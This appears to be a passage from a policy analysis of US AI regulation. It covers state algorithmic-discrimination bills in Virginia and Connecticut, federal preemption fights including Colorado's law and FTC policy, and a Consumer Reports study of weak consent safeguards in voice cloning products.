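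The New York data therefore support a clearer definition, but they do not show how many employers the existing one exempted. More audits appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 public reports by November 2024. They searched differently, so the two counts cannot be used to calculate a rate of growth. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer uses it. This definition seems better than Gedye's for the landlord's case, because anyone who sees the product can tell whether it produces a score.

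### A duty of care or a ban

Like Colorado's 2024 act, the Virginia and Connecticut bills combined a duty of care with a rebuttable presumption. A company that completed the required documents and procedures would be presumed to have met that duty unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Gedye raised three objections with both legislatures in nearly identical words. Civil rights law prohibits discrimination outright, so imposing only a duty of care implies that discrimination by software is less serious. A company might also comply with the new statute while violating employment law, which would confuse juries and complicate cases that used to be simple. Finally, judges might apply the weaker standard when interpreting the older statutes.

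The objection about confusion is the most practical, but legislators could address much of it by adding a sentence that says compliance with the new act is no defence under any other law. The worry about judges is speculative, and Gedye cites no case where this has happened. The point about seriousness is largely symbolic as long as the older prohibitions remain in force.

Gedye proposed instead to ban deployers from using AI in ways that cause discrimination and developers from selling products that discriminate. This would add little for deployers, since the Connecticut bill defined algorithmic discrimination as treatment or impact that was already unlawful. It would add more for developers because, as Wright and colleagues note, employment discrimination law focuses on the employer's dealings with the worker, and the software company is usually not directly responsible. Virginia's bill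 required only documentation from developers. Gedye wanted them to test for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group, and to keep a product off the market if the disparity was unjustified.

A ban could deter useful tools, because a landlord or employer cannot know in advance how a system will treat every group. The word "unjustified" reduces this risk considerably, since it would allow a test that measures something the job requires. New York's experience suggests that even a disclosure law deters some use. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers were doing the same. Whether this hurts applicants depends on how fairly people would have judged them instead, and Wright and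 colleagues could not say.

Illinois now has a ban of the kind Gedye favours, at least for employers. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice. It is too early to learn much from them. A ban alone has limits. A lawyer quoted by CIO Dive said that Texas's AI bill addresses discrimination but doesn't require anyone to check whether a system discriminates. Gedye's proposal would avoid that gap for developers because she paired the ban with mandatory testing.

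The presumption has a better justification than she allows, because testing can produce evidence against the company that pays for it. New York's audits report an impact ratio, which compares the rates at which software selects different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators traditionally treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, would score below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not posted them. Wright and colleagues suspect that lawyers advised some employers to risk the city's fine, at most $1,500 a day, rather than publish evidence for a discrimination suit.

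A presumption in favour of companies that test would reduce that fear, so the study Gedye cites about definitions also lends some support to a provision she wants removed. But a presumption that companies earn by completing documents mainly encourages them to complete documents. Legislators could grant it only to companies that test and then act on bad results. As a fallback, Gedye proposed keeping the duty of care and dropping the presumption, so that the standard of reasonable care could rise as testing became cheaper. That would leave companies less certain about how much testing is enough.

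In what appears to be its 2024 testimony on SB 2, Consumer Reports asked Connecticut to place a broader duty of care on developers of automated decision tools, but by February 2025 it wanted the duty replaced.

### Secrets, exemptions and lawsuits

Even a well-defined duty is hard to enforce if the attorney general can't get the relevant documents. Virginia's bill let companies withhold trade secrets and "other confidential or proprietary information", including from the attorney general. Gedye objected that the attorney general's office does not compete with anyone. Connecticut's April version let companies mark documents they gave the attorney general as exempt from public records requests, which suggests that a state can protect real secrets and still let its investigators see them.

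She also opposed a cure period in both states, since an attorney general can already drop a case when a company fixes the fault. If every company is guaranteed a chance to cure, it can save money by waiting for the attorney general's letter before it complies. Connecticut's April version had only a one-year grace period, which is easier to defend for a new and complicated law but would still have done little for a tenant whose apartment went to someone else in the meantime.

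Both bills exempted organisations covered by the health privacy law HIPAA, as well as systems that federal agencies had acquired. Connecticut's also exempted insurers. Gedye accepted that the state's insurance commissioner might write equivalent rules, but wanted the act to apply to insurers until that happened. Each bill also let a company refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer". She thought consumers could judge that for themselves, and suggested that Connecticut either cut the exception or limit it to cases where delay might endanger someone's life or safety.

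Gedye asked for a private right of action in her Connecticut letter but not in her Virginia letter. She argued that the attorney general already had many laws to enforce, and that Connecticut's civil rights and consumer protection laws let harmed residents seek redress themselves. New York City's experience supports her argument. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue and relies on an agency that, according to *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025), cannot start investigations and had reported no complaints as of 2024. But a right to sue helps only people who know that software assessed them, and it gives companies another reason to hide unfavourable tests. It would probably work best alongside a definition that leaves companies little choice about disclosure.

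### The case against the bills

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, opposed Connecticut's bill as too strict. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, argued that the bill's "open-ended" provisions would burden small firms most, because large companies have compliance teams, while some start-ups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off product work. He thought the state should let companies bring products to market and punish them if they break existing law, which already makes discrimination by software illegal. Legislators could then fill any gaps. He also blamed European regulation for the continent's shortage of large technology companies.

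The European comparison is weak evidence of what hiring or tenant-screening rules would cost in Connecticut. The point about small firms is stronger, and neither of Gedye's letters contains a cost estimate to counter it. She and Thierer agree that existing law applies, but disagree about whether anyone can enforce it against software that applicants don't know about. Thierer's plan to punish violations afterwards depends on somebody discovering them. Both also dislike vague terms, Thierer because he fears a vague law will cover too many companies and Gedye because she fears it will let too many avoid regulation.

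Virginia's Senate committee printed a revised bill the day after Gedye's letter, and the final version passed the Senate by 21 votes to 19 and the House by 52 to 46, according to the Virginia Public Access Project. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025. In his veto message, published by the Office of the Governor of Virginia, he wrote that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers, that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-changing industry, and that it would undo the state's progress in attracting start-ups. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the predicted cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to FastDemocracy.

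The privacy group EPIC said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that it was pleased with the veto, because the bill's loopholes would have made the law almost meaningless in practice. Industry groups had asked for the veto because they said the bill would stifle innovation. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination*, notes that observers had considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's act. The concessions to business lost the bill the support of consumer groups and did not win over the governor. Opposing a weak bill makes sense if a better one is likely to follow, which was uncertain in Virginia.

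### What Connecticut enacted

Connecticut took three years to pass a law. The state Senate approved the first SB 2 in April 2024, after the bill had lost its requirement to give people important information before a decision. In *Connecticut’s landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate*, Consumer Reports asked legislators to restore the requirement, and Gedye said it was "critical to get it right" because the bill could become the country's first broad law on AI bias. The bill died that year.

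Maroney's 2025 version cleared a committee on 21 March despite resistance from Governor Ned Lamont's administration, but it also failed to become law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) records economic development commissioner Daniel O'Keefe's view that the bill's discrimination provisions were unnecessary and that companies might leave the state. The state's human rights commission strongly supported the bill.

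In 2026 the legislature passed a different bill, SB 5, which Lamont signed on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). The law covers many uses of AI, but its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) describe these rules as disclosure duties that neither require risk assessments nor address algorithmic discrimination. The law therefore includes neither the disputed duty of care nor Gedye's ban.

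Connecticut's definition came closer to what Gedye wanted. Mondaq quotes the act as covering output that is a substantial factor "used to make or materially influence" an employment decision. An employer that gave a score the same weight as two other factors would probably have to disclose it. The landlord in the example would not, because renting an apartment is not an employment decision. The employment rules apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027, which may leave it unclear whether they cover software already in use by then. Particle.news' *Connecticut Enacts SB 5 to Regulate Employers' Use of AI in Hiring* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, so a job applicant who never gets a notice cannot sue under them.

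## Federal limits on state AI laws, and the voice cloning study

Colorado's and Connecticut's 2026 laws will help people only if they survive federal attempts at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject, and a court can find implied preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one. A moratorium is a form of preemption that stops states from regulating for a set period. Congress can impose one without writing any rules of its own, so companies may face no specific rules until it ends.

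Consumer Reports does not reject every kind of federal preemption, as its response to two proposals from the spring of 2025 shows. The NO FAKES Act would preempt many state laws on digital copies of real people but replace them with a federal ban on unauthorised copies. A provision in that year's House budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years without setting any federal rules. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a Senate subcommittee that Consumer Reports strongly opposed the budget provision but thought NO FAKES could work with amendments. He objected that NO FAKES largely exempted the makers of cloning tools, which troubled him more because the bill also preempted state law.

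### The ten-year ban

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed banning state laws on AI and automated decision systems, including those already passed. In a Consumer Reports statement, Gedye said Congress had "long abdicated its responsibility" to address new harms to consumers and would now stop states from doing so. The following week, in a second statement, she said Congress was removing safeguards without advancing real replacements for many of them. She also said states had already acted to protect their residents.

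The point about replacements is the strongest, because anyone could check it against the bill. The claim about existing protection was weaker. Consumer Reports' leading example was Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against unauthorised use of their voices, was a better example, as were the laws on intimate deepfakes that most states had passed. Gedye also cited the 2024 survey, but people's discomfort with AI does not show which level of government should regulate it.

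The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. By then, according to Consumer Reports, nearly 80,000 people had emailed lawmakers in response to its petition. Gedye welcomed the vote and said that future federal legislation should "complement existing laws". Later that month she described the vote as a consensus that states should be free to keep making AI rules. One vote is weak evidence of that consensus, since a senator could dislike a ten-year ban with no federal rules to replace the states' and still want a single national standard.

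### The case for one national standard

The best argument for preemption is that differing state and local laws burden small companies. A start-up that sells résumé-screening software might have customers subject to New York City's audit rule, Illinois's ban and, from 2027, disclosure rules in Colorado and Connecticut. The laws that define the covered software define it differently. If the start-up prepared for Colorado's 2024 act, it spent money on a law that the legislature replaced weeks before it was due to take effect. Such costs weigh most on small firms, as Thierer argued in Connecticut.

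Federal officials also argue that state AI laws threaten national competitiveness. When the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law in 2026, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that success in "the AI race" would depend on removing barriers to innovation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has warned of "50 discordant" state frameworks, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The argument has some force against rules on how companies build their most capable models, but much less against a rule that a landlord must tell an applicant about a score.

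Opponents of preemption reply that the patchwork of state laws is smaller than it looks. Brookman said states had passed relatively few laws specifically regulating AI or automated decisions. EPIC (2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first part of 2026, but says more than 80% did not advance and most covered limited uses in particular sectors. If that share holds for 2025, fewer than about 240 of that year's bills became law. That is still a lot for a start-up with one lawyer to read, though some laws won't apply to it. A company that screens résumés, for example, can ignore a law on election deepfakes.

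Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both, so neither "50" nor "more than 80%" measures conflict. An employer can usually satisfy several notice rules by giving everybody the fullest notice, so the start-up mostly faces duplication. That costs money, and a federal law could reduce it, but only by overriding stricter state rules as well as weaker ones. Whether consumers would gain depends on how strict the federal law was. Gedye wants federal law to "complement" state law, which suggests that she would want stronger state rules to survive, although she did not say so explicitly.

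### Pressure from the executive branch

After the Senate vote, the Trump administration looked for other ways to restrain the states. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed withholding federal AI-related funding from states with "burdensome" AI laws. Gedye objected in a Consumer Reports statement that the plan left unclear which laws would count as burdensome and "which federal funds are on the line". Without those details, a state legislator considering a notice requirement could not estimate how much funding the state might lose, and the uncertainty alone might deter some legislators.

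In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directs other bodies to act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* lists four main steps:

- a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court
- a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws
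- an FTC statement on when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI models
- a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws

The first court fight was over Colorado's 2024 act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a protected form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. This was apparently the government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department objected to the act's exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination, which it regarded as permission to discriminate.

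The legislature replaced the act in May, before the court had to decide any of this. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because new legislation was likely. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge then shielded companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after any ruling on an injunction. xAI's argument is also awkward for people who want one federal rulebook, because if the Constitution protects a hiring model as expression, it would restrict Congress as well as Colorado.

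Federal objections continued after Colorado narrowed its law. The FTC has proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that the agency is concerned with companies that design a system to put an undisclosed objective ahead of the user's own, not with ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology. The FTC accepts that the act does not expressly preempt state law, but says that a state law is preempted if it makes a company deceive its customers, because it then conflicts with Section 5. The FTC cites Colorado's revised law as an example, and Arnold & Porter reads the proposal as suggesting that federal law may preempt even this narrower version.

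Colorado's new law looks like a poor example of compelled deception. Its remaining requirements are mostly notice, correction and human review, none of which obviously requires a company to falsify a score. The FTC's own remedy further weakens its case because, according to Reed Smith, companies can avoid deceiving people by clearly and repeatedly disclosing how they steer a system. A developer that adjusted a hiring tool to prevent discrimination could therefore say so and comply with both federal and state law.

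The FTC's legal power is also doubtful. Before the proposal appeared, Jung (2026) argued in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the agency has limited authority to preempt state consumer protection laws. Jung is a lawyer at TechFreedom, so this criticism did not come only from consumer groups. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, and courts can reject that reading. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a joint comment on the proposal with the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and 19 other states, including Colorado and Connecticut.

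Congress could settle the question with an express preemption law. In a June 2026 letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and others urged Congress to reject one of that year's bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC's reliance on implied preemption suggests that Congress had not passed a general law displacing state AI rules by July.

### The voice cloning study

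Section 5 is also central to Gedye's work on voice cloning, but there she wants the FTC to use it against companies. Voice cloning software takes a short recording of someone speaking and generates new speech in the same voice. It is used for dubbing, narration and audio editing, and it can replace the voice of someone who can no longer speak. A scammer can also use it to call a grandmother in her grandson's voice and ask for bail money.

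In March 2025 Gedye published an assessment of voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports summarises it in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The researchers chose free or cheap products from companies with differing safeguards. They tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, recorded what each company asked of a new customer, read the privacy policies and sent the companies questions.

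ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required customers to confirm, for example by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. The researchers easily made a clone with all four. Descript and Resemble AI made misuse harder by requiring a spoken phrase first, although their safeguards were also imperfect. Despite its stricter consent check, Descript, like Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, required only a name or email address to open an account. NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI $1, while the other four charged nothing.

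The researchers picked the six companies for their variety, so the figure of four out of six can't be used as an estimate for the whole market. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists other limits, including the small sample, the reliance on what companies said about themselves, and the fact that some companies did not reply. These limits matter more for the findings on privacy than for the main result, because one successful clone is enough to show that requiring customers to tick a box does not stop them from cloning somebody else's voice.

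The study could not show how much fraud these products cause. Consumers reported losing $2.7 billion to imposter scams in 2023, but that figure includes scams with no cloned voice. Brookman's testimony includes a letter from a Consumer Reports member who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence and still believed that a caller was a nephew. Such stories are persuasive about how well the scam works, but they can't establish that software produced the voice, because a frightened relative may also believe a good mimic. NBC Miami notes that the "grandparent scam" is older than the technology and that there is little research on how often scammers use AI.

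### Recommendations and replies

Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for instance by having the speaker record a unique script, and take credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording. It also wanted companies to watermark their audio, offer a tool that detects it, block clones of public figures and refuse to generate phrases common in scams. More drastically, it suggested that companies consider supervising each cloning job instead of offering a do-it-yourself product.

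The consent check is the easiest of these to defend, since two of the six companies already had a version of it and were still in business. Supervision would probably end free and very cheap cloning, including for people with good reasons to want it. Determined criminals could also turn to open-source tools that no company supervises. Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* quotes Gedye's modest claim that companies had techniques to make unauthorised cloning "a bit harder".

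ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it screened customers, used a voice-based check and blocked clones of hundreds of public figures, and that it was adding signed metadata to its audio. Blocking well-known voices helps against calls like the fake Joe Biden robocall of 2024, which Brookman says a political consultant and a magician made with ElevenLabs. But it doesn't prevent the cloning of a private person's voice, such as a grandson's, and someone answering the phone can't inspect metadata. The voice-based check is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding of no technical barrier, unless ElevenLabs applied it only to some customers or products. Resemble AI told NBC that it recognised the potential for misuse and had "robust safeguards".

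### How far existing law reaches

The report argues that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law. Under Section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Brookman made this argument in his May 2025 Senate testimony. The injury is the money people lose to scams, which they cannot easily avoid because the software is designed to make voices that sound real.

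Brookman's closest precedent is Qchex, a company that let customers create cheques drawn on any bank account without properly checking that the account was theirs. The FTC sued Qchex successfully, even though its customers had committed the fraud. A voice cloning company that takes a customer's word about whose voice it is copying leaves a similar opening for fraud. He stressed that this is not strict liability, because Section 5 requires only precautions that are worth their cost.

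He weakened the argument by putting the voice cloning companies among businesses whose products are likely to be used mainly for harm, with few positive uses. Earlier in the same testimony he had said the products have many legitimate uses, and the study did not measure what customers do with them. He could have made the case without this claim by comparing a product with and without a consent check, since an honest customer cloning his own voice would spend perhaps a minute reading out a script.

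The FTC's leadership may take a narrower view. In 2024 the agency charged Rytr, whose software wrote fake product reviews, and Consumer Reports supported the settlement. Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, objected that the complaint did not identify any published review written with Rytr. Investigators could cite the Biden robocall in a case against ElevenLabs. For the other three companies, they would need to find actual victims, because a clone that researchers made of their own colleague would not meet Ferguson's objection.

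Even a successful case might cost the company little. Brookman told senators that the FTC cannot obtain fines for most Section 5 violations, and that in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its power to recover consumers' money in many cases. The agency had 1,221 full-time-equivalent staff, down from 1,746 in 1979, and expected to shrink further. State attorneys general therefore matter more, because they can bring cases under their states' consumer protection laws. Consumer Reports asked for state enforcement as well as federal action, and suggested that new legislation could ban voice cloning products that lack basic safeguards.

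Existing law should still work better for voice cloning than it does for tenant screening. Anybody can open an account with a voice cloning company and see what it checks, whereas a rejected tenant cannot test the landlord's software, a problem that disclosure would fix. Gedye can therefore consistently ask for new disclosure laws on automated decisions and for enforcement of existing law on voice cloning, though that enforcement depends on regulators being willing to act.

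### Pressure on the companies since 2025

In August 2025 Consumer Reports gave the FTC a petition with more than 75,000 signatures. In Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice cloning fraud*, Gedye called on the agency and on state and national policymakers to investigate companies with insufficient safeguards. The petition also asked the FTC to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked the voice-cloning companies ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED what they were doing to prevent scams, according to MLex's *US senator writes to AI voice-cloning companies about concerns over scams* (2026). In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she warned that callers could now convert their voices in real time during a live conversation.

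Speechify's product has changed since the study, though not necessarily because of it. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a script for the speaker to read as well as the box to tick. UCLA law students prepared the complaint, and the federation sent it to the FTC and state attorneys general in July 2026. Speechify's studio service now limits cloning to paid plans, which start at $19 a month. Both changes resemble Gedye's recommendations, but the complaint alleges that neither is effective. Regulators have not yet established whether that is true.

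The script may have made Speechify easier to sue. A company with only a tick box can be accused of unfairness, but one that displays a safeguard that does not work may also be deceiving its customers. A deception claim concerns the company's own conduct, so it avoids some of the difficulty of blaming a toolmaker for what its users do. The complaint relies on general consumer law and on newer state laws against impersonation and digital forgery in Pennsylvania, Washington and Tennessee. Tennessee's is the ELVIS Act, one of the laws Consumer Reports had cited when it opposed the ten-year ban.
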